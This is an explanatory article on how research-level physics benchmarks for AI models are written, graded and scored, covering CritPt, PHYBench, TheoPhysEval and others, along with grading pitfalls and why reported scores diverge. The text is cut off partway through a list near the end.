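# AI scores on research-level physics benchmarks: how the tests work, how fast scores have risen, and what the gains show

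## What physics benchmarks are and how their scores are reported

A physics benchmark is a fixed set of physics problems and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply. A model's score is usually the percentage of problems it answered correctly.

Physics attracts benchmark writers because solving a physics problem takes more than mathematics. The solver has to work out which laws apply and what to neglect before calculating. Since 2025 physicists have written increasingly hard sets of such problems, many of them unpublished, and scores on some sets have multiplied within months. A percentage score is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the answer key, how answers were checked, which tools the model had and how many tries it got.

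### Problems, reference solutions and graders

Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote the physics problems in *PHYBench* for language models. In one problem, the solver must find the tension in a string that holds up a moving ball. The reference solution, which is the answer they consider correct, is the formula T = 2mg + 4mv₀²/l, where m is mass, g is the acceleration of gravity, v₀ is a speed and l is a length.

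A grader then decides whether a model's answer matches the reference solution. The grader may be a program, another AI model or a person. This can be hard because a correct answer can take many forms. A model might write 2m(g + 2v₀²/l), which is the same tension. In a simpler example from *UGPhysics* (2025), a collection of undergraduate problems by Xin Xu and colleagues, the reference answer is 0.055 seconds and the model answers 55 milliseconds.

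Problems like these are closed-ended, meaning that each has one final answer that a grader can check against a key. This format makes it easy to test many models, but it limits the kinds of physics problems that can be included. Xu and colleagues left out every problem that asked for a proof, an estimate or an explanation, since none of these has a single right answer. A grader that checks only the final answer also gives full credit to a faulty derivation that happens to reach it, and no credit to an otherwise sound derivation with a sign error.

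### Models alone and models with tools

A model can work alone, reading the problem, reasoning for as long as its settings allow, and writing an answer. The most important setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much computing the model uses to reason before it answers. Developers label its levels with names such as High and Max.

An agent is a model running in a harness, software that lets it take many steps and use tools such as code or web search. For example, the model can write a short program, have the harness run it, and use the output in its next step. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, describes one such harness for office work in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The harness allows up to 500 turns per task, lets the model run code on an isolated computer without internet access, and ends the run when the model submits its files.

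Whether a model is tested alone or as an agent can determine whether a physics problem is feasible. If the answer is a number that comes out of a long numerical integral, an agent can compute it, while a model alone has to work through the arithmetic in text. The details of the harness also affect scores. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times higher on a set of puzzle games, with no change to the model itself, once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed the history when it grew long. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a report that names only the model is incomplete.

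### Four levels of difficulty

Physics benchmarks run from coursework to research, and one example from each level is enough to show the range.

*UGPhysics* contains 5,520 undergraduate-level problems from exercise books, covering 13 subjects from mechanics to semiconductor physics. Xu and colleagues tested 31 models on it in early 2025, and the best, OpenAI's o1-mini, answered 49.8% of the problems correctly.

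PHYBench has 500 problems, which go up to the level of the Physics Olympiad, the competition for secondary-school students. They require little specialised knowledge but long chains of reasoning about a described situation. Qiu and colleagues gave the problems to 81 physics students at Peking University, 50 of them gold medallists in the Chinese olympiad. The students averaged 61.9%, compared with 36.9% for the best model at the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

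Graduate-level questions usually come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in many academic fields. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*) collected them from nearly 1,000 experts because leading models already scored above 90% on older tests. They rejected questions that models could answer at the time, which partly explains the low initial scores. OpenAI's o1 scored highest on the full exam, at 8.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which cannot read images, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. The 230 physics questions, 202 of them without images, are called HLE-Physics.

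CritPt (pronounced "critical point") tests research-level physics. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 challenges, all new and unpublished, based on their own research. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) compare the difficulty to a warm-up project for a beginning graduate student. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 5.7% of the challenges without tools, 10.6% when it could run code, and 12.6% when it could also search the web.

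GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that OpenAI describes as its flagship (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026), has since taken all four tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Yale University, lists the model's scores. The last column below shows those scores before the Yale team corrected any problems or grading. The UGPhysics and PHYBench scores are based on 100 problems each.

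| Level | Benchmark | Best score in the first paper | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | UGPhysics | 49.8% | 83.0% |
| Olympiad | PHYBench | 36.9% | 26.5% |
| Graduate | HLE-Physics | 13.4% (all subjects, text-only questions) | 47.3% |
| Research | CritPt | 12.6% (with tools) | 32.3% |

The last column is odd because GPT-5.6 Sol apparently did worse on olympiad problems than on research-level ones, and worse on PHYBench than a model from the year before. It had no tools in either the PHYBench or the CritPt test, though its effort setting was higher on CritPt. A person who can manage a small research project can normally solve problems about strings and pulleys, so something besides difficulty probably affected these scores.

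### Two ways to count several attempts

Language models do not answer the same way every time. On the one CritPt challenge with a public solution, GPT-5 with code and web search was right in two runs out of five. The result of a single run would have been more or less luck, so testers usually give a model several attempts at each problem and then have to choose how to count them.

Suppose there are N problems and k attempts at each. Let x_ij equal 1 if attempt j at problem i is correct, and 0 if it is wrong. Then

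$$\text{mean@}k = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} x_{ij}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le k} x_{ij}.$$

Mean@k is the average share of correct answers over k attempts at each problem, and pass@k is the share of problems the model answered correctly in at least one of k attempts.

The two can lie far apart. Take a model that tries four problems four times each:

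| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Problem B | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Problem C | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Problem D | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

Four of the sixteen answers are right, so mean@4 is 25%. Every problem has at least one right answer, so pass@4 is 100%. A second model that solves problem A on all four attempts and never solves the others would score 25% on both measures. Someone who only needed problem A solved would much prefer the second model.

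Mean@k measures how often a user who asks once will get a right answer, while pass@k measures the range of problems that the model can solve at least occasionally. A high pass@k is useful to someone who can recognise the right answer among several wrong ones, for instance by substituting it back into an equation. It is much less useful where checking an answer takes as long as solving the problem, a difficulty that physicists who had tried models in their own research described to Zhu and colleagues.

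Increasing k makes mean@k less noisy without changing it on average, but it can only raise pass@k. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in four is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Guessing also inflates pass@k. On a multiple-choice question with five options, four independent random guesses include the right answer about 59% of the time. Roughly a quarter of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are multiple-choice.

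Zhu and colleagues also report a stricter figure, the share of challenges that a model solves in at least four of five runs. GPT-5 with code and web search scored 10.0% on this measure, a little below the 12.6% average.

Names for these measures vary. Zhu and colleagues refer to mean@5 as average accuracy over five runs. Artificial Analysis uses "pass@1" for the same kind of average over all repeats, so its pass@1 scores are comparable to mean@k scores from other sources, not to pass@4 or pass@5 scores.

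### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so close to the highest attainable score that it no longer separates the best systems. That maximum may be well below 100%, because some correct answers are marked wrong when the answer key has errors.

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. It can raise a score without any gain in reasoning, because the model may recall an answer instead of deriving it.

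### One model, two scores

Some of these distinctions bear on a disagreement that became visible in September 2026. The public leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3% on CritPt, while Ansari and colleagues reported 87.5% for the same model on a version that physicists had corrected. Scores were low across the leaderboard, whose top entry in late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 35.7%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does not provide an independent check because it takes its CritPt results from the same leaderboard.

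The leaderboard reports a mean@5 and the Yale team a mean@4, so both measure reliability, and one extra attempt cannot produce a gap of 55 points. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at Max effort both times. The leaderboard covers 70 challenges and the corrected version 54, but this difference explains at most part of the gap. Even if the model had failed every attempt at the other 16 challenges, a score of 87.5% on 54 would still come to 67.5% on all 70, more than twice the leaderboard's score.

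That leaves the corrections to the problems, the grading, and the tools, which the Yale team allowed and the leaderboard did not.

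## How experts write research-level physics problems

Corrections to CritPt's problems account for part of the gap between its two scores. Physicists writing a research-level test problem must make it new but solvable from public knowledge, with one definite answer that nobody can reach by guessing. Very little real research meets these requirements as it stands, so most of their work is reshaping it into problems that do.

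### Writing and reviewing a CritPt challenge

Professors, postdoctoral researchers and senior doctoral students from 30 institutions wrote CritPt's 71 challenges, working with Zhu and colleagues for seven months. Twenty-five of the challenges are in condensed matter physics, which studies solids, liquids and other systems of many interacting particles. Fluid dynamics and biophysics have two each. Nearly half of the challenges belong to more than one field.

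The rule that problems be unpublished applies above all to the answers. A web search must not turn up the final answer, but everything a solver needs to derive it must be public. Authors usually met this rule in one of three ways:

- They modified a published result so that the old answer no longer held, as a follow-up project might.
- They applied a known method to a specific system where the application was not routine.
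- They asked for an intermediate step that a paper had skipped.

Some experts also drew on failed attempts and tedious calculations, which are rarely published. Zhu and colleagues consider this material too specialised to appear in later publications, which lowers the risk of contamination.

Each author first received at least an hour's introduction to language models and the rules of the benchmark. The author then submitted a problem with a worked solution, often more detailed than a journal paper, including derivations, code and supporting data. The coordinators usually sent a draft back three or more times, and up to ten times for the most complex problems. During these rounds, physicists and AI researchers read models' answers together, looking for ambiguous wording, formatting trouble and loopholes. Researchers from neighbouring areas then reviewed the problem, other experts checked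 the algebra, and a science writer edited the text.

Each challenge took more than 40 hours of expert effort on average, or over 2,800 hours for the whole set. Epoch AI describes the 40 hours as review time, but Zhu and colleagues give it as the time spent creating a challenge. Despite this work, other physicists found defects in the set in 2026.

### Answers that are hard to guess

Guessing is a particular problem in physics because many calculations end in a familiar value such as 0, 1/2 or π, whatever the details of the system. In condensed matter physics, materials with different microscopic structures can have the same topological number, a whole number that stays fixed when the material changes slightly. A model trained on many such results could give the right answer despite faulty reasoning.

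CritPt therefore uses systems and quantities for which a wrong line of reasoning would lead to a different answer. Most final answers contain at least one quantity specific to the problem, such as a decimal number with several digits, a large integer or a formula that depends on the number of dimensions. If a formula has too many equivalent forms to compare reliably, the answer must be a short Python function, which the grader runs on test cases.

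For a few problems, experts have to use yes-or-no questions. They ask several related ones and give credit only if every answer is right. Random guessing has a 50% chance of getting one question right, but only about a 3% chance of getting five right in a row.

### Challenges, checkpoints and the different counts

A challenge opens with the background and conventions a supervisor would give a new student, followed by one main question. Each challenge also has two to four checkpoints, 190 in all. A checkpoint may cover one stage of a long derivation, a simpler version of the problem (one dimension instead of three, say) or a special case such as high temperature.

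Models work through the checkpoints in order within one conversation. Zhu and colleagues ran this test in two ways. In one, the model had only its own earlier answers to build on. In the other, it received the correct answer to each checkpoint before starting the next, so an early mistake could not affect later steps. The full challenge is a separate test in which the model gets only the setup and the main question. CritPt scores on public leaderboards are for full challenges.

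Zhu and colleagues wrote 71 challenges. They published one with its solution as an example and kept the solutions to the other 70 private. Only those 70 count towards a score, so some sources give the total as 71 and others as 70. Artificial Analysis describes a benchmark of 71 challenges and says on the same page that it runs 70. The test includes 187 of the 190 checkpoints written, because the public challenge has three.

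The count of 75 challenges comes from an American Physical Society conference abstract by Zhu and colleagues, which also lists 200 checkpoints instead of 190. They don't explain the difference there, but they describe the collaboration as ongoing, so the abstract may count the collection at a different stage. The team has since released a revised set, CritPt v2, also with 70 challenges, and Artificial Analysis uses only a "Hard Subset" of it in its overall index of models. A CritPt score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the version and subset.

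### The public example

The public challenge, "Quantum Error Detection", is about a code for detecting errors in quantum computers, which store information in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Operations on qubits sometimes go wrong. The code spreads the information of two logical qubits over four physical ones. It can detect many errors but cannot correct them, so the operator discards any run in which an error is detected.

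The circuits consist mainly of CNOT gates, which flip one qubit depending on the state of another. After each CNOT gate, an error occurs with probability p and is equally likely to be any of 15 kinds. Solvers must find the fidelity F, which measures how closely the final state matches the intended one and equals 1 for a perfect match.

Checkpoint 1 uses a circuit with two CNOT gates and asks for the fidelity of the four physical qubits before anyone discards a run. Each gate produces one entangled pair of qubits, meaning a pair whose states are linked. Three of the 15 errors leave such a pair unchanged, so a pair comes out right with probability 1 − 12p/15. Both pairs have to be right, which gives

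$$F_{\text{physical}} = \left(1-\frac{12}{15}p\right)^2.$$

Checkpoint 2 keeps the circuit but asks about the two logical qubits after the operator has discarded the runs with visible errors. Damage to only one pair always shows up. An error goes unnoticed only if both pairs suffer the same damage. There are three types of damage, each with probability 4p/15 per pair, so this happens with probability 3 × (4p/15)², or 16p²/75. Dividing by the share of runs that survive, and multiplying top and bottom by 75, gives

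$$F_{\text{logical}} = 1-\frac{16p^2}{75-120p+64p^2}.$$

Checkpoint 3 is identical to the full challenge. It uses a different circuit with five CNOT gates and a fifth qubit, which the operator measures at the end as an extra check. The solver has to follow how errors from each gate spread through the later ones. The reference solution, written here with whole-number coefficients, is

$$F_{\text{logical}} = 1-\frac{162000p^2-259200p^3+153600p^4-32768p^5}{253125-1147500p+2376000p^2-2457600p^3+1269760p^4-262144p^5}.$$

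A solver is unlikely to guess these coefficients. The required answer is also more exact than a working physicist might need. For small p, it is close to 1 − 0.64p². At an error rate of 1% per gate, both expressions put the chance of a faulty result below one in 10,000. A solver who gave only the approximation would get no credit, despite understanding most of the physics.

The checkpoints make the challenge easier by introducing the method on a circuit small enough to work out by hand. A model given only the full challenge has to find that approach itself.

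### Three other designs

*CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) covers condensed matter theory. A panel of professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote its 50 problems, which they would expect a strong graduate student or research assistant to answer. Seven of the eight categories each cover one method, such as quantum Monte Carlo, which uses random sampling to estimate the properties of many-particle systems. Many problems test judgement more than calculation. For example, one requires the solver to identify which standard methods can efficiently find the lowest-energy properties of a magnetic model in one dimension and in two.

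The answers in CMT-Benchmark are shorter than those in CritPt and sometimes easier to guess. One published example has the answer "1;3", and another offers four options of which one is correct. Most multiple-choice problems offer more than five options and allow several correct choices, which makes lucky guesses much rarer. Even five options would give 31 possible non-empty answers.

TPBench, which Chung, Gao and colleagues published in 2025, has 57 new problems in theoretical physics, mainly high-energy physics and cosmology, graded by difficulty from simpler problems to research-level ones. A model that fails all the research problems can still earn a meaningful score, and its results show roughly how hard a problem it can solve. CritPt's checkpoints serve a similar purpose within each challenge. CritPt also based its answer formats partly on TPBench.

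The most recent of these sets, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October 2026 and presents 50 unpublished problems. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. The project grew out of an informal trial described in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave an AI model a problem that he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected, and he and a colleague decided to repeat the experiment on a larger scale.

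Contributors had to meet three criteria:

1. The problem relates to current physics research.
2. It has a known solution that is simple to verify but difficult to guess.
3. Nobody can look the solution up, in the published literature or elsewhere.

Raju's team also asked contributors not to publish their solutions soon. That ruled out most work in progress, since physicists normally want to publish it. Some contributors searched their notes for results they had never written up. More often, they took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its parameters so that the new answer did not follow from the old one.

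This recipe produces problems that take much less work to write than to solve. The contributor already has the code and the derivation and only needs to modify them, while anyone else has to find the paper, understand it, reconstruct the calculation and then adapt it. Supervisors often set such exercises for students starting research, and Chandra and colleagues note that researchers sometimes write "incremental papers" in the same way.

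If an answer was naturally a formula, the team usually added numerical values to the question. One contributor asked for the rate at which axions, hypothetical light particles, turn into photons inside a material. The final version gives the material's properties and two axion masses, so the answer is a pair of numbers.

TheoPhysEval's criteria call for unpublished answers, but some contributors used AI tools while working out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that a few answers leaked to model developers. The problems in both TheoPhysEval and CMT-Benchmark are now public, which makes them more vulnerable to contamination than those in CritPt, whose solutions are private.

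### A worked case: the Page time of a black string

One TheoPhysEval problem is only two sentences long. Its setting is "a black-string background with two branes at equal angles", π/10 from the vertical, in a space called AdS₄. The solver must find the Page time by comparing two kinds of minimal surface, with the temperature set to 1/(2π), which fixes the unit of time. Chandra and colleagues deliberately kept the wording terse so that a solver has to know the field to understand the question.

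The Page time, named after Don Page, is the moment when the entanglement between a black hole and the radiation it slowly gives off stops growing. Physicists measure this entanglement with an entropy. In Stephen Hawking's original calculation, the entropy keeps growing for as long as the black hole radiates, but if black holes preserve information, as quantum theory requires, the growth has to stop at some point.

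A black string is a black hole stretched along an extra dimension. AdS₄ is four-dimensional anti-de Sitter space, a curved spacetime with three dimensions of space and one of time. Theorists like to work in it because of holography, the idea that gravity inside such a space is equivalent to a quantum theory without gravity on its boundary. The branes are sheets that form two walls of the space, and the defect is the edge where they meet at the boundary.

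Holography turns the entropy into a problem of geometry, because the entropy is proportional to the area of the smallest suitable surface. There are two candidates here. A horizon-crossing surface runs from the defect on one side of the black string's horizon, through the interior, to the defect on the other side. Its area grows with time because the interior stretches. A brane surface runs from the defect to a brane, and its area stays constant. With G for Newton's gravitational constant, and taking the total area of each candidate, the entropy is

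$$S(t)=\frac{1}{4G}\min\{A_{\text{crossing}}(t),\,A_{\text{brane}}\}.$$

At first the horizon-crossing surface has a smaller area than the brane surface, and the entropy grows. The entropy levels off at the Page time, the time t at which the two areas are equal.

Chandra and colleagues expected a solver to take four steps.

1. Find a 2021 paper by Geng, Karch and colleagues on a similar problem in five-dimensional anti-de Sitter space. The paper also makes the terms of the question clear.
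2. Adapt its equations from five dimensions to four. This is straightforward but requires care, because the number of dimensions enters the formulas in several places.
3. Solve the resulting differential equations with a numerical script. They have no solution in closed form and become singular at the end points, where some terms grow without limit. The solver approximates the solution by a series near those points and then uses a shooting method, which guesses an unknown starting value, follows the solution to the far end and adjusts the guess until the conditions there hold.
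4. Compare the areas and read off the time at which they are equal.

Raju, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, needed about a day for the new calculation. He and his colleagues estimate that before modern AI agents, few people knew both the physics and the numerical techniques, and that those people would have needed several days.

Changing the number of dimensions was a good test of whether a solver had adapted the calculation or copied it. Two of the five agents that Chandra and colleagues tested used the paper's formulas for five dimensions without changing them. An answer copied this way is wrong, even though every formula is correct in its original setting.

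### Keeping or dropping the problems that models can solve

After collecting drafts, benchmark writers who use adversarial selection drop or rework the problems that current models already solve, while those who use representative selection keep them so that the set resembles the problems physicists actually meet.

CMT-Benchmark is adversarial. Pan and colleagues gave their problem writers a shared spreadsheet that could send a draft to GPT-4o and three versions of Google's Gemini. The writers could see at once which wording defeated the models and revise accordingly. When all four models had failed a problem, another writer reviewed it. TheoPhysEval is representative. Its organisers asked contributors for the hardest problems they could think of but did not reject any because an agent could solve them. CritPt lies in between. Its problem writers studied models' answers while revising, but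 Zhu and colleagues avoided choosing problems that exploited a particular model's weaknesses.

Adversarial selection is designed to lower the starting score, and it can also make later progress look faster than it was. Suppose physicists draft 100 problems. An older model solves 40 of them every time, another 40 half the time, and the remaining 20 never. The physicists run the model once on each draft and keep the ones it fails. On average they keep 40 problems, 20 that the model solves half the time and 20 that it never solves. A newer model later solves the first group of drafts every time, the second group three-quarters of the time, and the third group half the time.

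| | All 100 drafts | The 40 drafts that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 25% |
| Newer model | 80% | 62.5% |
| Gain | 20 points | 37.5 points |

Both columns compare the same two models, but the gain looks almost twice as large on the surviving drafts because selection removed the problems that left no room for improvement. The older model failed every surviving draft during selection, so its score on them was 0% at that point. When tested again, the same model scores 25% because it had failed some of the drafts by chance.

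Something similar seems to have happened with CMT-Benchmark. The four models on the spreadsheet had failed each accepted problem, yet they scored between 2% and 14% in the final test. The most likely reason is random variation between attempts, although the final test also used its own formatting instructions. When authors reworded a problem and tried again, the models had more chances to fail by bad luck. The selection also makes comparisons between models less fair. GPT-5 scored highest in the first results, but a problem could be accepted without GPT-5 having failed it. Measuring how much selection exaggerates the gains would require the rejected drafts and the models' results on them.

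Adversarial selection also lets problems with wrong reference solutions through more easily than good ones, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. Only the human review that follows can catch these errors.

The main argument for adversarial selection is that a benchmark has to leave room for improvement. When TheoPhysEval appeared, the best agent solved 49 of its 50 problems, leaving almost no room. Chandra and colleagues could have lowered the scores by adding more problems like the one that no agent solved, but they preferred a set that reflects difficult problems from actual research. When Kagan-Kans asked about a second version, Raju said there would not be one because contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could.

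The representative set is more informative than an adversarial one for judging whether an AI system can handle a research group's calculations. Its score estimates the share of such problems that the system can solve, at least among hard ones that fit the format. A score on an adversarial set mostly measures how far the system has moved beyond the models available to the problem writers.

### Physics that does not fit the format

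Quantum field theory, the framework behind particle physics, has many hard calculations with definite answers, and it accounts for seven problems in TheoPhysEval, the most of any field. Chandra and colleagues found such problems harder to construct in some other fields. The number of problems per field also depends on whom the organisers knew, so it is only a rough guide to how well each field suits the format.

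Written problems can test only part of experimental physics. A language model cannot run laboratory equipment, so in CritPt's experimental challenges it has to design an experiment or interpret the results under realistic constraints.

Inverse problems, which start from an observation and look for the law behind it, are difficult to write fairly. In one TheoPhysEval problem, the solver is given a picture of a curve and must find a differential equation with at most five terms that produces it. The author had the equation first and drew the curve from it, but the solver has only the picture. The problem is also hard to convert into one with a numerical answer, and it is the one problem that no agent solved.

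Large numerical projects can fit the format, but the grading then leaves out much of what makes them trustworthy. In one linked series of TheoPhysEval problems, an agent writes software from scratch to compute the electronic structure of atoms and then of a crystal. The first problem requires the agent to compare its results with published reference data and to study how the energy converges as the numerical grid becomes finer. A physicist would want both checks before relying on the software, but the grade depends only on a separate table of final numbers.

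Important results are missing because Chandra and colleagues advised potential contributors to publish them directly, and most physicists would have done so anyway. The remaining problems are "turn-the-crank" ones, which extend known results with known techniques. Solving them requires familiarity with current research and accurate work, but the contributor has already chosen the question and knows that it has an answer.

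## How answers to physics problems are graded

A grader has to recognise a correct answer even when it uses a different algebraic form, different units, or different conventions for signs and normalisation.

One question in HLE-Physics shows how an answer can lose credit over a sign. It asks for the force between the ends of a thermally isolated polymer chain when the ends are a small distance x apart. The reference solution is F = 3E(0)x/(nℓ)², where E(0) is the chain's kinetic energy at zero extension, n is the number of mass points and ℓ is the length of each link. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a longer formula and noted that it reduces to −3E(0)x/(n²ℓ²) for very small x. The minus sign means that the force pulls the ends together, while the reference solution gives only the size of that force. The grader gave no credit, but Ansari and colleagues later ruled that the two answers agree.

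The choice of normalisation can change the numerical answer. Some physicists describe a particle's spin with Pauli matrices and others with spin operators, which are half as large. An energy built from products of two of them is four times larger with Pauli matrices. If the problem does not say which to use, both energies are correct, but only one matches the answer key.

A grader that is too strict about such differences rejects correct answers, and one that is too lenient accepts wrong ones.

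### Comparing formulas with SymPy

SymPy is a free Python library that does algebra with symbols. PHYBench uses it to compare formulas in four steps:

1. A program extracts the formula that the model has put in a box at the end of its response, and strips out formatting commands.
2. A second library translates the typeset formula into a SymPy expression.
3. SymPy simplifies the model's formula and the reference solution separately, treating every variable as positive.
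4. SymPy tests whether the two are equal, using both algebra and numerical checks.

The extraction and translation steps are fragile and can fail on the reference solution as well as on the model's answer. Qiu and colleagues found an example in OlympiadBench, an older set of competition problems. For a problem about the power that a circling charged particle radiates, the answer key contained only the starting point of the derivation, a product of four quantities with unknown exponents, instead of the final formula. The grader therefore marked the models' answers wrong, although most were correct.

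SymPy may also fail to show that two equal formulas are equal. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no procedure can decide equality in every case for expressions that combine ordinary arithmetic with functions such as the sine, the exponential and the absolute value. Treating every variable as positive makes simplification easier, but it also means accepting x where the correct answer is |x|.

Answers with several parts are even harder to grade. One of the 1,401 advanced problems in the PRISM-Physics benchmark is about a diver slowing down under water. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the equation of motion as m dV/dt = −bV², and the reference solution was m d²x/dt² = −b(dx/dt)². These are the same equation, because the speed V is dx/dt. The other parts differed only in layout and "approximately equal" signs, but the rule-based grader gave the whole answer zero. PHYBench avoids this difficulty by requiring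 a single expression and rejecting equations and decimal approximations.

CritPt collects final answers in a Python template, so it doesn't have to translate typeset formulas. The model first solves the problem in ordinary text, then fills in the template in response to a second prompt. Zhu and colleagues separated the two steps so that formatting rules would not interfere with the reasoning. Their grader starts with SymPy's standard checks and adds routines written for particular answers where those checks are not enough. A model can still lose credit by copying its formula incorrectly into the template.

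### Tolerances and test inputs

If the answer is a number, the grader usually accepts any value x close enough to the reference value x₀:

$$|x-x_0|\le \tau\,|x_0|.$$

The tolerance τ must allow for rounding and for differences between numerical methods without accepting answers based on wrong physics. In CritPt, the experts set it for each problem. Exact results must by default agree to 12 significant digits, so a model whose answer is π²/6 has to submit the formula in code rather than 1.645. A relative tolerance like the one above doesn't work when the correct value is zero, because only an exact zero passes.

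When CritPt asks for a Python function instead of a formula, the grader runs it on inputs chosen by physicists and compares the outputs with those of the reference solution. TPBench and SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, use the same method.

The method depends on the choice of inputs. Suppose a model answered CritPt's public challenge with a function for the approximate fidelity, 1 − 0.64p², instead of the exact one:

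| Error rate p | Exact fidelity | Approximation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999934 | 0.999936 | 0.0002% |
| 0.1 | 0.9914 | 0.9936 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.553 | 0.840 | 52% |

With a tolerance of 1%, a grader that tried only the first two inputs would accept the approximation. Zhu and colleagues asked their experts to cover the physically meaningful range and the edge cases, which should catch most answers of this kind.

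Because running submitted code is risky, CritPt's grader runs it in isolation, permits only a few libraries and normally stops it after 30 seconds, although experts can allow more time for heavy calculations. A correct function fails if it runs too slowly. If an answer has several components, all must match.

### Expression Edit Distance and the rope problem

PHYBench also has a way to give partial credit, the Expression Edit Distance (EED) score. A program represents each formula as a tree in which every number, variable, function and operation is a node. It finds the smallest number of nodes that it must insert, delete or replace to turn the reference tree into the model's tree. Dividing this distance by the size of the reference tree gives r, which determines the score:

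$$r=\frac{\text{Distance}(T_{\text{ref}},T_{\text{model}})}{\text{Size}(T_{\text{ref}})},\qquad
\text{score}=\begin{cases}100 & r=0\\ 60-100r & 0<r<0.6\\ 0 & r\ge 0.6\end{cases}$$

Suppose the reference solution is 2L sin ωt and the model writes 2L sin 2ωt. The reference tree has seven nodes: 2, L, ω, t, the sine and two multiplications. Inserting one node, the extra 2, turns it into the model's tree, so r is 1/7 and the score is about 46.

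Leaving out a whole term carries a smaller penalty than deleting its nodes one at a time. The penalty for removing a branch of x nodes is 5 + 0.6(x − 5) when x is above five, so it is 8 for ten nodes. Qiu and colleagues introduced this discount because the terms of a physics formula often have separate meanings. An electric potential, for instance, may be the sum of contributions from an external field, a charge and a dipole, and a solver who forgets the dipole has still worked out the other two.

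Partial credit extracts more information from each problem. Qiu and colleagues estimate that 500 problems with EED scores distinguish models about as well as 1,500 marked right or wrong. But the score measures how similar two formulas look, and all nodes count equally. A wrong exponent can give a tension the dimensions of an energy, yet lower the score no more than a wrong numerical factor.

The score can also be wrong when an answer is fully correct. In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls of weight P touch one another on a smooth table, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top, and the solver must find the tension T in the rope.

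The four centres form a regular tetrahedron. Supporting the top ball takes a force of P/√6 at each of its three contacts, and the horizontal part of that force, P/(3√2), pushes each lower ball outwards. The rope pulls each lower ball inwards with a force of √3 T. Equating the two gives T = P/(3√6), which was GPT-5.6 Sol's answer. The reference solution was √6 P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 shows that they are equal:

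$$\frac{P}{3\sqrt6}=\frac{\sqrt6\,P}{3\times 6}=\frac{\sqrt6\,P}{18}\approx 0.136\,P.$$

The grader gave this answer an EED score of 0. PHYBench's stricter accuracy measure gave it nothing either.

The failure probably occurred during extraction or translation rather than in the edit distance calculation. SymPy automatically rewrites 1/(3√6) as √6/18, so the two trees should have been identical. PHYBench's program also returns zero whenever any step produces an error, on the assumption that the model formatted its answer badly. A score of zero can therefore mean either that the formula was entirely wrong or that the program could not read it.

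### AI models as judges

An AI judge receives the question, the reference solution and the tested model's response, and decides whether the final answers agree. It can handle unusual notation, units and answers written in words, so it suits benchmarks with many kinds of questions. Artificial Analysis uses an AI judge for HLE-Diamond, a revised 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam. UGPhysics combines a SymPy program with an optional AI judge.

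Zhu and colleagues decided against AI judges for CritPt because they consider such judges too sensitive to superficial details, such as the wording of the prompt and the format of the answer, especially when the physics is beyond the judge's ability. The polymer question supports their concern, since Humanity's Last Exam uses an AI judge.

Even so, AI judges seem to reject far fewer correct answers than purely rule-based graders do. Ansari and colleagues had physicists review the questions on which a grader had rejected all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. The following rough estimates, based on their counts, leave out any of these questions that were flawed and assume that every accepted answer was right. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use only rules, the model answered 158 questions correctly, and the graders rejected its answers to 88 of them (56%). On UGPhysics and HLE-Physics, where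 grading involves an AI judge, the graders rejected its correct answers to 7 of 189 questions (about 4%).

Part of this difference arises because Humanity's Last Exam includes multiple-choice questions, which are easy to grade. But Ansari and colleagues also cite two studies that found similar problems with mathematics graders. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that widely used checkers often rejected answers equivalent to the correct one, and Yosef and colleagues (2026) found errors in how symbolic graders handle units and number formats.

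The physicists did not review the answers that these graders accepted, so their counts do not measure how often an AI judge makes the opposite mistake and passes a wrong answer. That error rate matters for the corrected scores, including the 87.5% on CritPt, because Ansari and colleagues used an AI judge to produce them.

### Turning every answer into a number

Chandra and colleagues wanted to avoid both algebraic comparison and AI judges in TheoPhysEval, so they fixed values in the questions to turn formulas into numbers. They also fixed values for irrelevant quantities, so that the list of values does not reveal what the answer depends on. They had considered having a model convert each formula to standard notation before a program compared it with the reference solution, but rejected this as an extra source of error.

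Two correct solvers could have answered the original question about axions turning into photons with different symbols, units or descriptions of the solid. The final version adds:

- a formula for the solid's response, in which it absorbs energy only in units of 16.6 eV;
- a refractive index of 1.5;
- an axion–photon coupling of 10⁻¹⁰ GeV⁻¹;
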